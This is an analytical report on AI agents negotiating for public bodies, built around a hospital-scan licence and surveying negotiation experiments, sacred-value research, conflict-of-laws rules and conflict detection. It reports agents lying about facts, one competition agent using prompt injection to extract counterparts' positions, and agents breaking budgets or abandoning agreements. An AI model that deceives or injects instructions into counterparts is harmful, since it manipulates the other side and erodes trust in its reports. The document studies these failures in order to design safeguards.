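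The best style therefore depends on what the principal loses if talks fail. If five institutes want the archive, the agency can risk using a more forceful agent than if only one does. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, quotes a related caveat from Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, that a side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even when the other side is cold or disrespectful. A small state that depends on a large neighbour's market could be in that position.

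MIT Sloan (2026) announced the published results in June 2026, sixteen months after the competition. The agents never negotiated with a counterpart they remembered from earlier talks, so the competition couldn't test whether a reputation for warmth or toughness helps over time.

Reputation matters more in Diplomacy, where players deal with the same rivals round after round. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label eight tactics in messages from human games. All eight correlated positively with territorial gains in the same year. Discussing specific moves had the strongest correlation, at 0.24, followed by building rapport, at 0.20.

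Those correlations are weak. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for less than 6% of the variation in gains. Causation may also run the other way, since a player in a strong position may have more allies to write to.

Li and colleagues then had three models with 8 to 24 billion parameters, all released in 2024 or 2025, write replies at 1,000 points in the human games. The models used a different mix of tactics from people. Further training on messages from players who had gained territory brought the models' mix closer to people's. The models didn't play full games, so it is unknown whether this change would help them win more often.

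### When one side has the better agent

*Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave 69 of its employees an agent each and $100 to spend. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy. The agents then traded with each other in the company's chat system without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

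Anthropic ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four versions, Claude Opus 4.5, then a frontier model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, which is substantial given the median price of $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller, and the same buyer got it for $38 when Haiku did.

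The people with the weaker agent did not notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's 4.05. Of 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce.

In Anthropic's Project Deal, instructions to bargain hard had no significant effect on prices after adjusting for the higher asking prices set by people who gave such instructions. This seems to conflict with the MIT competition, but entrants there had days to refine detailed strategies. Project Deal was also much smaller, so it could have missed a modest effect. Still, its result suggests that a principal can't make up for a weak model just by telling it to be tough.

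*The Automated but Risky Game* found that weaker agents also got worse deals in more expensive purchases. Nine models, the newest of which were OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 from 2025, bargained over electronics, vehicles and property. Compared with DeepSeek-R1 bargaining against itself, weaker models paid 1–2% more when they bought from DeepSeek-R1 and received 7–14% less when they sold to it. The average price in this comparison was about $1.4 million, so property probably accounts for most of the effect.

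On those figures, the agency would lose more from a weak agent than the institute would, because the agency is the seller. But the advantage in Project Deal was almost the same for buyers and sellers. The imbalance may come from details of the other experiment, in which, for example, only the seller knew the wholesale cost.

Both sets of figures come from consumer sales, so they don't predict how much a state would lose. The same problem could still arise between jurisdictions. For example, A might require its agencies to use a model that runs on servers in A, while B's institute can use the strongest model on the market. Project Deal shows that the agency couldn't rely on its officials to spot a poor deal afterwards. To test its agent beforehand, the agency could simulate the institute with the strongest model it can obtain and compare the results with those of a negotiation between two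 equal agents.

### Keeping to a limit

Buyers' agents in *The Automated but Risky Game* had a fixed budget and instructions to reject any price above it. GPT-4o-mini exceeded the budget least often, at a rate of 0.36%, and Qwen2.5-7B most often, at 11.76%. Even o3, the strongest negotiator overall, had a rate of 2.73%, more than seven times that of GPT-4o-mini. Some sellers' agents also accepted prices below cost, especially when the buyer's budget was very low.

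A shop might tolerate a few such errors in a thousand small sales, but a health agency negotiating one licence for its whole archive could not tolerate even one. The blocking software that already protects the agency's hidden limits would prevent this error, whichever model the agency used.

The results look better in *PieArena*, where most models never accepted a deal worse than their outside option. But Zhu and colleagues had first screened the models with tests, one of which required them to walk away reliably when there was no zone of possible agreement. This probably excluded many of the models most likely to accept a bad deal from the main experiment.

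An agent can bargain badly even when software blocks it from exceeding its limits. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, buyers' agents with generous budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford. The average discount was almost nine percentage points lower at the highest budget than at the lowest. Some agents told the seller their budget when asked and then paid more than the list price.

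This is a reason to give an agent a tighter limit than the true one. If the institute would pay up to €9 million for the archive, it could tell its agent to stop at €7 million and report back. The agent can't reveal or drift towards a figure it hasn't been given, but it will sometimes interrupt an official over a deal it could have closed under the true limit.

A mandate also needs a rule for ending talks. Weaker buyer agents often kept asking for a discount after the seller had named a final price, until they reached the 30-round limit. An agent can also obey every limit and still do something its principal didn't want. In Project Deal, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

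### Lies and manipulation

Agents also make false statements. In *PieArena*, a judge model assigned Gemini 3 Pro a lie rate of 39.9%, GPT-5.2 33.9% and Grok 4 11.3%. Rates were often higher when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 23% in cases with several issues and 50% in a case about price alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest price talks rely more on claims the other side can't check, such as costs and rival quotes.

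An agent that lied more than its counterpart tended to get a slightly larger share of the surplus. An increase of one standard deviation in that difference was associated with a gain of only about two percentage points. Judge models can make mistakes, although the researchers compared theirs with other models and with human ratings.

Some false statements have no clear strategic purpose. An agent in Project Deal claimed it had replied late because it was busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects the agent was playing the role of a person online. The agency should therefore require its agent to link each factual claim to a document. If the agent claims that another institute has offered €5 million, software can check whether the offer exists before the message goes out.

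Manipulation can also exploit weaknesses that people don't have. A *prompt injection* is text written so that the other side's model treats it as an instruction. In the MIT competition, one of the best agents at claiming value used prompt injection to make counterparts reveal their bargaining positions. It then held out for terms at least as good as those they had revealed.

That agent ranked in the bottom 12% for the impression it left on its counterparts, which hurt its overall result because the competition also scored impressions. The overall winner relied instead on working through its priorities, possible concessions and the other side's likely aims before making offers. Its instructions included safeguards to keep this reasoning private.

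Newer models may resist such attacks better than GPT-4o-mini did, but Project Deal provides little evidence either way because its participants were colleagues with no strong reason to attack each other. A hostile negotiator in another jurisdiction could have more money at stake and face little risk of prosecution. The negotiator could also put the instruction in a draft contract or an annex instead of a message. These risks are a further reason to withhold secrets from the agent and have separate software enforce its mandate.

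### Losing track of an agreement

Honest agents can still fail to carry out what they agreed. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) gave pairs of agents a shared stock of resources, such as wood and stone. Each agent had its own projects, which needed different amounts of these resources. The agents sent up to five messages each and then placed separate orders. If the combined orders exceeded the stock, neither agent earned anything. Each game had four rounds.

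The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. The researchers used only problems that every model could solve alone with full information, so a pair was unlikely to fail because the problem was too hard.

Across 720 games, the agents ordered too much in 15.7% of rounds, and in 24.7% where their projects conflicted most. Two copies of GPT-5 mini found the best joint plan in 87% of rounds when their projects were fully compatible, but in only 38% when the conflict was greatest. Talking still helped in the games with the most conflict, where pairs that could talk earned 63% of the possible joint reward, compared with 18% for pairs that couldn't.

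A judge model found an abandoned agreement in 42% of the rounds with excessive orders. In some of these, one agent proposed a division, the other accepted it, and the first then worked out a new division as if they hadn't talked. In others, an agent switched to an order that would have benefited it more. The agents may have forgotten the agreement or deliberately cheated, and Yao and colleagues leave distinguishing the two to later work.

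In a further 120 games, letting GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash see each other's projects from the start reduced only some of their mistakes. They ordered too much in 8.1% of rounds, down from 12.3%, and almost stopped dividing resources equally when another division would have been better. But they abandoned agreements nearly as often as before, and were about twice as likely to repeat a poor plan without trying to improve it.

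These games are simplified, and the study didn't include the strongest models of the time. Still, the failure concerns commitments rather than prices, so it is more relevant to public agencies than most findings from consumer sales. Suppose the two agents agree that the institute may keep the scans for seven years, discuss the fee for another forty messages, and then draft a licence that allows ten. A shared list of accepted terms would catch the error. Each agent would confirm an entry when it accepts a term, and software would compare the final licence with the list before anyone signs.

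The software would also need to reject unclear entries. In *PieArena*, Claude Opus 4.5 produced a valid final record in only 68% of cases. The invalid records often had the correct terms but included an added explanation.

In the games with the most conflict, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini together earned 80% of the possible reward, compared with 64% and 68%, respectively, when paired with copies of themselves. Agents from different developers therefore did not necessarily understand each other less well, which is encouraging for jurisdictions that want to choose their own models.

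### Six countries in a trade war

*TradeWar* is the closest of these experiments to negotiation between states. Its agents represent six invented countries that trade goods such as cobalt and machinery over five years. Each country has import and export targets. It can see the others' tariffs and some economic indicators, but not how urgently they need a deal or the worst terms they would accept. All the language-model agents ran on GPT-4o-mini.

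The countries can negotiate only in the first quarter of each year. A deal goes through six steps:

1. **Invitation.** One country invites another, and they agree on which products to discuss.
2. **Bargaining.** They take turns making offers, for up to 50 rounds.
3. **Translation.** Software converts the accepted proposal into a standard form. This states the two countries, the product, which country imports it, whether the deal changes a tariff or a trade share, by how much and for how long.
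4. **Signature.** Each country decides whether to sign the translated terms.
5. **Validation.** Software checks that the countries already trade the product, that the term is of a permitted type and that the shares add up. It discards any term that fails.
6. **Settlement.** The new terms take effect, and at the end of each quarter the software calculates how much the exporters deliver.

A *trade share* is the part of a country's demand for a product that goes to one supplier. Suppose a country buys 20% of its machinery from P, 50% from Q and 30% from R, and then promises P a share of 30%. Q and R lose sales, although they had no part in the deal. They divide the remaining 70% in their old proportions, so Q's share falls to about 44% and R's to about 26%.

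A promised share doesn't guarantee delivery, because an exporter can promise more than it can supply. Suppose P can export 100 machines, but its agreements entitle one customer to 90 and another to 60. Each agreement is valid by itself, but P can't carry out both. If the customers have equal priority, they receive 60 and 40 machines, in proportion to what they were promised.

### Why so many agreements achieved so little

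*TradeWar* scores each country's economy from 0 to 100. Growth and the trade balance each count for 20% of the score, and unemployment, inflation, export targets and import targets each count for 15%. The experiment compared five kinds of agent over 100 games. In each game, one kind controlled three countries and another controlled the other three.

| Agent | Proposals agreed | Economic score |
|---|---|---|
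| Random choices | 15% | 38.4 |
| Fixed rules | 35% | 46.9 |
| Language model told to reason step by step | 75% | 57.1 |
| The same, with a memory of the current game | 80% | 60.2 |
| TACTIC, which also learns from the results of past deals | 85% | 68.8 |

The basic language model reached agreement 75% of the time but scored only 57.1. *TradeWar* identifies two reasons. In a "superficial agreement trap", the agents agree in conversation but never produce a valid term. These cases still raise the agreement rate, which counts proposals when the agents accept them. In an "execution-binding failure", the terms are valid but do little good, for instance because the exporter lacks capacity or the agents chose the wrong product.

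In one example, a country was 24% short of its export target for machinery. When it negotiated a vague promise of broad market access, the shortfall was still 21% at the end of the year. The shortfall fell to 10% when the other country insisted on a specific trade share and a limited tariff cut.

*TradeWar* concludes that the agreement rate is a poor guide to economic value, but in its own table the agreement rate ranks the five agents in the same order as the economic score. The agreement rate is a much worse guide to how far apart their scores are. Moving from fixed rules to the basic language model raised the agreement rate by 40 percentage points and the score by about 10 points. Moving from the basic model to TACTIC raised the agreement rate by only 10 percentage points but the score by almost 12 points. *TradeWar* illustrates the two failures with selected cases without counting how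 often each occurs, so it is unclear how much of the low score each explains.

TACTIC does better partly because it records what each deal delivered and lowers its trust in countries that fell short. Software also checks TACTIC's proposals before it signs. Over 20 consecutive games, its score rose from 58.2 to 73.2, while a version that kept no memory between games reached 65.2. In one case, TACTIC stopped asking for a larger share of vehicle sales after a year with almost no benefit. It proposed a smaller machinery deal at the next talks, and the shortfall in machinery exports fell from 22% to 9%.

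The same team designed TACTIC and the game, so the agent may suit this game unusually well. Governments also can't replay a treaty negotiation 20 times. It is easier to transfer the simpler parts of the method, such as checking whether a promise is specific and whether the other side can keep it.

The agency and the institute could make both mistakes. "The parties will cooperate on secure access" obliges nobody to do anything specific, though it sounds like progress. A specific promise, such as 5,000 hours of computing time a month on A's servers, is worthless if other licensees have already booked the servers. The agency's agent should compare each promise with what A can supply before it marks the issue as settled.

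Agreements can also fail because conditions change. When the researchers halved the capacity of the energy-exporting country, TACTIC's score fell by 25% and the basic language model's by 42%. A seven-year licence needs terms for comparable events, such as a long outage of A's servers.

*TradeWar* is a test for software and doesn't try to model real diplomacy. Its countries have no courts or voters, and every term they can sign is a number an agent can raise or lower. None of them refuses on principle to sell a product, so the experiment can't show whether an agent would recognise such a refusal or just keep improving its offer.

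## How to recognise and locate a conflict of values

The institute may refuse many proposals in the talks over the hospital archive, usually because it wants better terms. Occasionally it would not accept any terms, and then the agency's agent should stop bargaining on that issue. The agent can look for three signs of such a value conflict: a party may refuse to trade whatever it is offered, the parties may disagree about what would be fair, or the law may rule out bargaining on the subject. None of these signs is conclusive. An agent that suspects a value conflict also has to find out which commitments conflict. Ordinary software does this well if somebody has written the commitments down.

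### Refusal to trade

Philosophers often call two options *incommensurable* when neither is better and they aren't equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates this with Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing whether to become a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be.

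The same test works on a principal. The agency's director had no view on whether €450,000 for six years is better than €330,000 for three. Someone could raise the first figure to €455,000 and ask her again. If she now prefers it, the two deals were probably about equal to her. If she still can't choose, they may be incommensurable. Some philosophers think such cases only show that "better" is a vague word, like "bald", and others think people just lack the knowledge to rank the options. On any of these views, the agent has no ranking to work from.

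A flat refusal to trade often reflects a simple ranking of values rather than a conflict between them. James Griffin described *trumping*, in which even the smallest amount of one value outweighs any amount of another. An agency that puts patients' confidentiality above any fee has a clear ranking of this kind, and software can enforce it as a fixed limit.

Psychologists have studied a stronger kind of refusal, in which people object to the comparison itself. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a *sacred value* as one that a community treats as infinitely important, so that nobody may weigh it against ordinary goods such as money. On this account, a parent who works out a price for their child has failed as a parent, even if they never sell the child.

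In one experiment, 228 people read about Robert, who runs a hospital's care management. In one version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old called Johnny or use the money for equipment and salaries. In the other, he had one liver for two dying boys. The researchers also varied what Robert chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought, and they measured the readers' outrage on a scale from 1 to 7.

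When Robert had to choose between saving Johnny and keeping the money, outrage averaged 1.5 if he quickly saved Johnny and 3.4 if he saved him after long thought, although Johnny got the same transplant either way. Outrage was highest, at 5.7, when Robert thought for a long time and kept the money. When two boys needed one liver, long thought lowered outrage from about 4.4 to 3.2.

This matters for an agent because its log records its deliberation. If the agency's agent works through twelve possible prices for security access before rejecting them all, patients who read the log would probably judge the agency much as those readers judged the slow Robert. The agent therefore needs to recognise this kind of subject before it considers any price.

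An agent can't rely on one list of sacred subjects for every jurisdiction. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked politically active American students about buying and selling things like organs, votes and adoption rights. The idea outraged liberals, conservatives and socialists but hardly bothered libertarians. The groups were small, with only 12 libertarians, but if students in one country differ this much, officials in A and B may differ too.

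### When offers of money backfire

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested how people react when offered a material benefit in return for compromising on a sacred value. They surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, all of whom opposed compromise on the issues in question. The researchers classed 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and roughly 80% of the refugees as absolutists because they ruled out any trade, however much it would benefit their people.

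Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. In a version for students, the deals were as follows:

- **Compromise alone.** There would be two states, and Palestinians would give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem.
- **Compromise with money.** Israel would also pay each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years.
- **Compromise with a symbolic concession.** Israel would instead formally give up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank.

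Adding a material benefit reduced opposition among people who weren't absolutists, as an economist would expect, but increased both anger and support for violence among absolutists. Symbolic concessions softened the absolutists' reactions, although they didn't make people more confident that the deal would work. Among absolutist settlers, for example, a symbolic concession cut the odds of strong support for a violent response by three quarters.

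The size of an offer can matter too. *Reframing Sacred Values* (Atran and Axelrod, 2008) reports that families and supporters of Palestinian suicide bombers, when asked how much compensation a bomber's family should receive, found 10,000 dinars more acceptable than 100,000, and a million much less acceptable than either. In interviews, people accepted a small sum as help after the loss of a wage earner or a home, but a large one would have made the death look as if it had been done for money.

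An agent could watch how the other side responds to higher offers. If the institute raises its offer for a clause on security access from €6 million to €8 million and the agency's replies become angrier, money is probably making things worse. A tough bargainer may also harden after a higher offer, because the rise suggests that more is to come, but will usually name a higher price.

The agent should not make offers just to see the reaction, because the offer itself does the damage. It is safer to ask, as the surveys did, whether any benefit could justify the term. But a negotiator who is bluffing will also answer "no", since they lose nothing by saying so. The agent should therefore look for evidence from before the talks, such as a published policy or an earlier deal that the party gave up for the same reason.

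These experiments differ considerably from a negotiation over a licence for hospital scans. The peace deals were hypothetical, and the participants were answering a survey in the middle of a violent conflict, not negotiating for an institution. Later support, such as *What Sustains Wars*, comes largely from the same research programme, so it adds little independent confirmation.

Sacred values may also be less fixed than people claim. *Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values* (2017) points out that most of the research involves low stakes, and argues that people must defer less to such values as the stakes rise, because nobody has unlimited resources for every sacred cause. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, writes that people often accept a forbidden trade once someone presents it as routine, or as a tragic choice between two sacred values.

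Atran and Axelrod reply that an observer can always redescribe a refusal as holding out for some greater reward, such as glory, but doing so doesn't help predict anything. Their example is the Lakota Sioux, who have refused hundreds of millions of dollars for the Black Hills because they regard the land as part of their identity.

An agent needs to know whether more money will help in these talks, but it doesn't need to settle whether a value is infinite. Tetlock's finding about presentation is also a warning, because a persuasive agent might get an official to accept security access by calling it a "compliance allowance". The official's consent would be poor evidence that the patients, who may never have heard of the allowance, would accept the access.

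### Disagreement over what is fair

A party can be willing to trade and still reject a deal on principle. For example, the ten-year package in A costs the agency €3 million and is worth €9 million to the institute. The agency's agent proposes to split the gain equally, which gives a fee of €6 million. The institute's agent replies that a public body should charge researchers its costs plus 20%, which gives €3.6 million. Both fees lie in the zone of possible agreement, but if neither agent will give up its principle, they lose the deal.

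*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses *normative disagreement* to mean a difference over the principle for choosing among outcomes that benefit everyone. Its simplest example is a game in which two players each choose Bach or Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, one player gets 4 points and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, neither gets anything.

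A respectable principle supports each way of coordinating. Bach gives the highest total payoff, while Stravinsky gives the most to the worse-off player. Tossing a coin between the two gives the players average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which maximises the product of their gains, as in Nash's bargaining solution.

Some claims about fairness are much weaker. If one option gave the two players 15 and 10, and a second gave them 1 and 11, the second player would do slightly better under the second option, but no principle that treats the players alike would favour it. An agent could therefore reasonably treat a demand for that option as self-interest.

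Stastny and colleagues then trained agents separately and paired them, much as two jurisdictions might build their agents without consulting each other. The learning methods were designed to encourage cooperation. The agents typically cooperated in games with one obvious way to do so, such as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When a game had several defensible ways to cooperate, they did slightly worse if they followed the same principle and much worse if they followed different ones.

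In one of these games, players collected coins on a grid, and some agents mistook the other player's idea of fairness for cheating and punished it. The agency's agent could make the same error by recording the institute's €3.6 million figure as bad faith.

To address this, the researchers gave an agent a set of acceptable principles. When the agent detected that the other player was following a different principle, it picked again from its own set, and it punished only actual cheating. In the Bach or Stravinsky game, coordination then failed only if the two agents' sets shared no principle.

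This flexibility can leave the more accommodating side worse off. If the agency's agent accepts both an equal split and cost plus 20%, while the institute's accepts only cost plus 20%, they will settle on cost plus 20%, or €3.6 million. The agency would then get €2.4 million less than under an equal split. The director should therefore decide which principles an agent may accept.

The experiments used simple simulated agents, most of which knew exactly what the other player stood to gain. In the archive talks, only the institute knows the figure needed for an equal split, and only the agency knows the figure needed for cost plus 20%.

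Each side has also chosen the principle that favours it, so the agent should check whether the principle is sincerely held. It could ask whether the institute would accept the same formula for other licences. If a licence cost the agency €4 million and was worth €5 million to the institute, cost plus 20% would set the price at €4.8 million, and an equal split would set it at €4.5 million. The dispute is about principle if the institute would still pay the higher price, and about money if it would switch to an equal split.

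### Markers in the law

States bar private parties from bargaining over some subjects, and an agent can look up which ones. In the European Union, *Regulation (EC) No 593/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), which lawyers call Rome I, determines which country's law governs a contract. The parties can usually choose that law, but the regulation limits the effect of their choice.

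Under Article 21, a court can refuse to apply a foreign provision if applying it would be "manifestly incompatible" with the public policy of the court's own country. Suppose A is an EU member, and B's law governs the licence and lets a data holder sell patients' records without their consent. A court in A might refuse to apply that provision. "Manifestly" makes this a strict test, so a difference between A's law and B's isn't enough.

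Article 9 of the regulation covers *overriding mandatory provisions*. These are rules that a country regards as crucial to its public interests, such as its political, social or economic organisation, and they apply whatever law the parties choose for their contract. A ban on giving foreign authorities access to patient scans could be such a rule. *Overriding Mandatory Provisions*, in the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law, explains that these rules serve the state's public goals rather than balancing the interests of the contracting parties. That is why the parties can't avoid them by choosing another country's law.

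The weight of such a rule depends on which court hears the dispute. A court can always apply the overriding rules of its own country. It may also give effect to those of the country where the parties perform the contract, if those rules make the performance unlawful. Rules from elsewhere have less force. *Foreign Overriding Mandatory Provisions Under the Regulation (EC) No 593/2008* (Kronenberg, 2018) discusses a 2016 case about a teacher at a Greek state school in Germany whose pay Greece had cut. The EU's Court of Justice held that if the work was performed in Germany, a German court could not apply the Greek cuts as law, but could consider them as facts where German law allowed it. The agent should therefore record which courts could hear a dispute over the licence, as well as which rules each state considers crucial.

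A *blocking statute* goes further and forbids people to comply with a particular foreign law or demand. Since 1996, an EU regulation has prohibited European companies from complying with certain American sanctions. A French law restricts the disclosure of sensitive business information for use in foreign proceedings. These statutes are the clearest legal sign of a conflict, because a legislature has considered what another state demands and rejected it. They also expose companies to penalties whichever law they obey.

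Legal markers show what a state won't leave to a contract, but not why. A government may impose currency controls to protect its reserves without anyone regarding the controls as sacred. A's rule that scans must stay on servers in A could be meant to protect patients or A's data centres, and the statute's preamble may help show which. A serious commitment may also appear in no statute. For example, the agency might have promised patients on a consent form that only doctors and researchers would see their scans.

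Statutes rarely state that they are overriding, so courts often have to decide whether they are. The agency's lawyers should therefore list the provisions in A and B that are likely to be overriding before the talks, and software can alert the agent whenever a draft term relates to one.

### Finding the constraints that clash

A draft licence may have forty clauses, so the agent needs to identify which commitments conflict rather than only warn that a conflict exists. Its software already checks each draft term against the encoded rules of both jurisdictions. If no combination of terms passes, the software can look for the *smallest conflicting set* (in computer science, a minimal unsatisfiable subset), which is a group of constraints that can't all be met together but could be if any one of them were removed.

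For access by B's security service, the set has three members:

1. A forbids foreign access to the scans without a court order.
2. B compels anyone there who controls data to hand it over without a court order.
3. The institute in B controls the scans.

These three constraints cannot all be met, because B's law would require the institute to hand over the scans and A's law would forbid it. Any two can be met together, so a deal is possible if any one of the three is dropped.

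| Constraint dropped | What the deal could look like | Who could make the change |
|---|---|---|
| A's ban | The institute controls the scans and hands them over on demand | A's legislature |
| B's duty to hand over data | The institute controls the scans, and the security service needs a court order | B's legislature |
| The institute's control | The agency keeps control, runs the institute's analysis in A and sends back measurements | The agency and the institute |

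The table shows that the two parties can make only one of these changes by themselves. It doesn't show which change is best, and that choice is for people to make.

It also shows why storing the scans in A isn't enough. B's duty depends on who controls the data, not where the servers are. If researchers in B can log in and copy the scans, a court there may well decide that the institute controls the data. The third exit therefore depends on what "controls" means in B's law, so the agency should ask a lawyer in B before relying on it.

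The software can find the set by elimination:

1. It checks the full list of constraints and finds no possible deal.
2. It removes one constraint and checks again.
3. If there is still no deal, it leaves that constraint out. If a deal appears, it puts the constraint back.
4. It repeats this until it has tried every constraint once.

Suppose the list also contains a minimum fee of €3 million, a maximum fee of €9 million, a ten-year limit on retention and A's storage rule. Removing any of these four still leaves no possible deal, so the software leaves them out. Removing any of the other three allows a deal, so the software puts them back. This takes seven checks after the first one, while checking every combination of the seven constraints would take 127.

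A licence can contain more than one clash. If the list also includes B's rule on keeping research data in B, that rule conflicts with A's storage rule. Elimination would then find only one of the two clashes, and which one would depend on the order in which the software removed the constraints. Removing one constraint from that clash would not be enough to make a deal possible. The software should set aside one constraint from the clash it has found and search again, repeating this until a deal is possible.

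Finding a conflicting set doesn't show that the conflict is about values. If the agency needs at least €3 million and the institute can pay only €2.5 million, the set consists of two fee limits and the parties have an ordinary difference of interest. Labelling each constraint with its source, such as a fee limit, a factual claim, a statute or a promise to patients, helps to distinguish the kinds of conflict. In the example of the security service, the labels show a rule conflict. The legal markers and the agency's list of reserved matters then suggest that a value conflict may lie behind it.

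The method misses disputes over fairness, because both €6 million and €3.6 million satisfy every limit. The software would report that deals exist while the agents remained deadlocked. To avoid this, each side should be able to enter a principle as a constraint. The software would then list "split the gain equally" and "charge cost plus 20%" as a conflicting set of two.

It also misses any commitment that nobody has recorded. The institute's draft promises to "comply with lawful requests from public authorities", which seems harmless until someone reads it alongside B's law on handing over data. A language model might make that connection.

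### Whether language models notice these conflicts

A model can read the draft, B's statute and the agency's consent form together and suggest constraints that the lawyers missed. The *CrossLex* test found that recent models answer questions about a single jurisdiction's law well. But detecting a value conflict also requires the model to recognise that a party means its refusal. The model then has to report the conflict instead of looking for wording that hides it.

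Training can push a model towards agreement. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 1,100 invented dilemmas. Two copies of the model took opposing positions and talked for up to seven turns. Another model judged whether they had agreed on a concrete plan and, if so, scored the outcome from 0 to 5. The reward was zero if they hadn't agreed.

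During training, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of turns fell from about 2.3 to 1.9. A third model preferred the trained model's resolutions to the original's in 57–63% of the counted comparisons. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may reflect "premature compromise", which their measures can't distinguish from a real solution. The scoring also gave the agents no reason to report that two positions were irreconcilable, even when they were.

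One example shows how an agreement can avoid the conflict. A therapist's client has confessed to a serious crime for which someone else is in prison. One agent defends patient confidentiality and the other justice for the prisoner. The trained model recommends guiding the client towards a voluntary confession, and the judge preferred this to the original model's answer. But if the client refuses, the therapist must still choose between confidentiality and justice for the prisoner.

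Agents negotiating the licence could do something similar by agreeing that the institute will "make every effort to protect the scans from disclosure". Both sides could accept that wording, but the institute would still have to hand over the scans when B's security service asked for them.

Cultural bias is another risk. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus and colleagues gave a model questions from international opinion surveys. Its default answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When the researchers asked it to answer from another country's perspective, its answers moved towards that country's but sometimes relied on stereotypes. Translating the questions into another language didn't reliably make the answers closest to those of its speakers.

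That study measured a model's opinions rather than its ability to detect conflicts, and models have changed a lot since 2023. Still, a model more familiar with A's commitments than with B's might treat A's refusal as a matter of principle and B's as a bargaining position. If both sides use the same model, both agents may miss the error.

Research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, may have made conflicts of values harder to detect. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 frequently cited papers and found that most never define values and instead rely on preferences, often expressed as choices between two answers. Such a choice can't show that a person finds the comparison itself offensive.

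The agency can use its simulated talks to check for these faults too. It could run 200 of them, half with a hidden value conflict, and count the conflicts the agent misses and its false alarms. It could then swap the parties, so that B's officials give the refusal A's gave before. If the agent detects 90 of the 100 conflicts when A refuses but only 60 when B does, it is biased. People from both jurisdictions should decide which cases contain a real conflict, because a model judging them may share the agent's bias.

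### The case for richer records of values

*Full-Stack Alignment* argues that part of the problem is how software stores values. A ranking of preferences can record that the agency prefers no deal to one with security access, but not why. Written instructions such as "protect patients" can express more, but a model must still decide what protection means in each new case. The paper proposes *thick models of value*, which record how a value is structured, what justifies it and how it relates to other values.

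The reason for a refusal can matter a great deal. If the agency refuses because patients agreed only to care and research, it should also refuse access by A's own police. If it refuses because it distrusts foreign governments, it might let A's police see the scans. Both reasons produce the same ranking in the talks with the institute, but a court order from A's judges might resolve the second objection but not the first.

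The paper's main example is a method called Moral Graph Elicitation. Participants discuss a difficult case with a language model, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. They describe what they would pay attention to when making the choice, to get past slogans such as "pro-life" and "pro-choice". Participants then judge which of two values would be wiser to follow in that situation, and software combines their judgments into a graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

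That result is encouraging, but it comes from one country, and the participants weren't negotiating for anyone. *Full-Stack Alignment* describes thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

The method could also remove the commitments that an agent most needs to detect. Some participants who initially wanted ChatGPT to cite the Bible against abortion later described their concern as giving the girl a chance to consult experienced mentors. That may be what some of them really cared about, but others may value obedience to scripture for its own sake, and the new description would make their position look much easier to reconcile with everyone else's than it is.

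Smart and colleagues share the objection to treating preferences as values. They also worry that replacing people with models in the training and evaluation of AI can leave people with fewer ways to contest the values a system adopts. This concern also applies to a model that interviews officials and summarises what they hold sacred. Smart and colleagues cite a more radical critic, Marcus Arvan, who argues that reliable alignment is impossible. One of his reasons is that people persistently disagree about morality. This is less of a problem for detecting conflicts, since the agent only has to report the disagreement. His other reason, that a model which behaves well in every test may still behave differently later, applies equally to a conflict detector.

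A modest version of the idea would be enough for the hospital scans. Each entry could contain the commitment, the reason for it, the document it comes from and the cases it covers. It should also keep the official's original words, so that both sides can check whether "never" has become "preferably not" in the structured version.

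## When and how the agents hand a conflict to people

Access by B's security service is a reserved matter, so the agency's agent must pass the institute's draft clause to the director. For most other terms, it is less clear whether the agent should refer them. An agent needs to refer some clauses or it will eventually sign something its principal would have rejected, but referring every doubtful clause creates more work than the agent saves.

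### Reserved matters and uncertain cases

An agent should refer every reserved matter to people, however confident it is about the answer. It should refer any other term when the expected loss from deciding alone exceeds the cost of a review:

*p* × *L* > *c*

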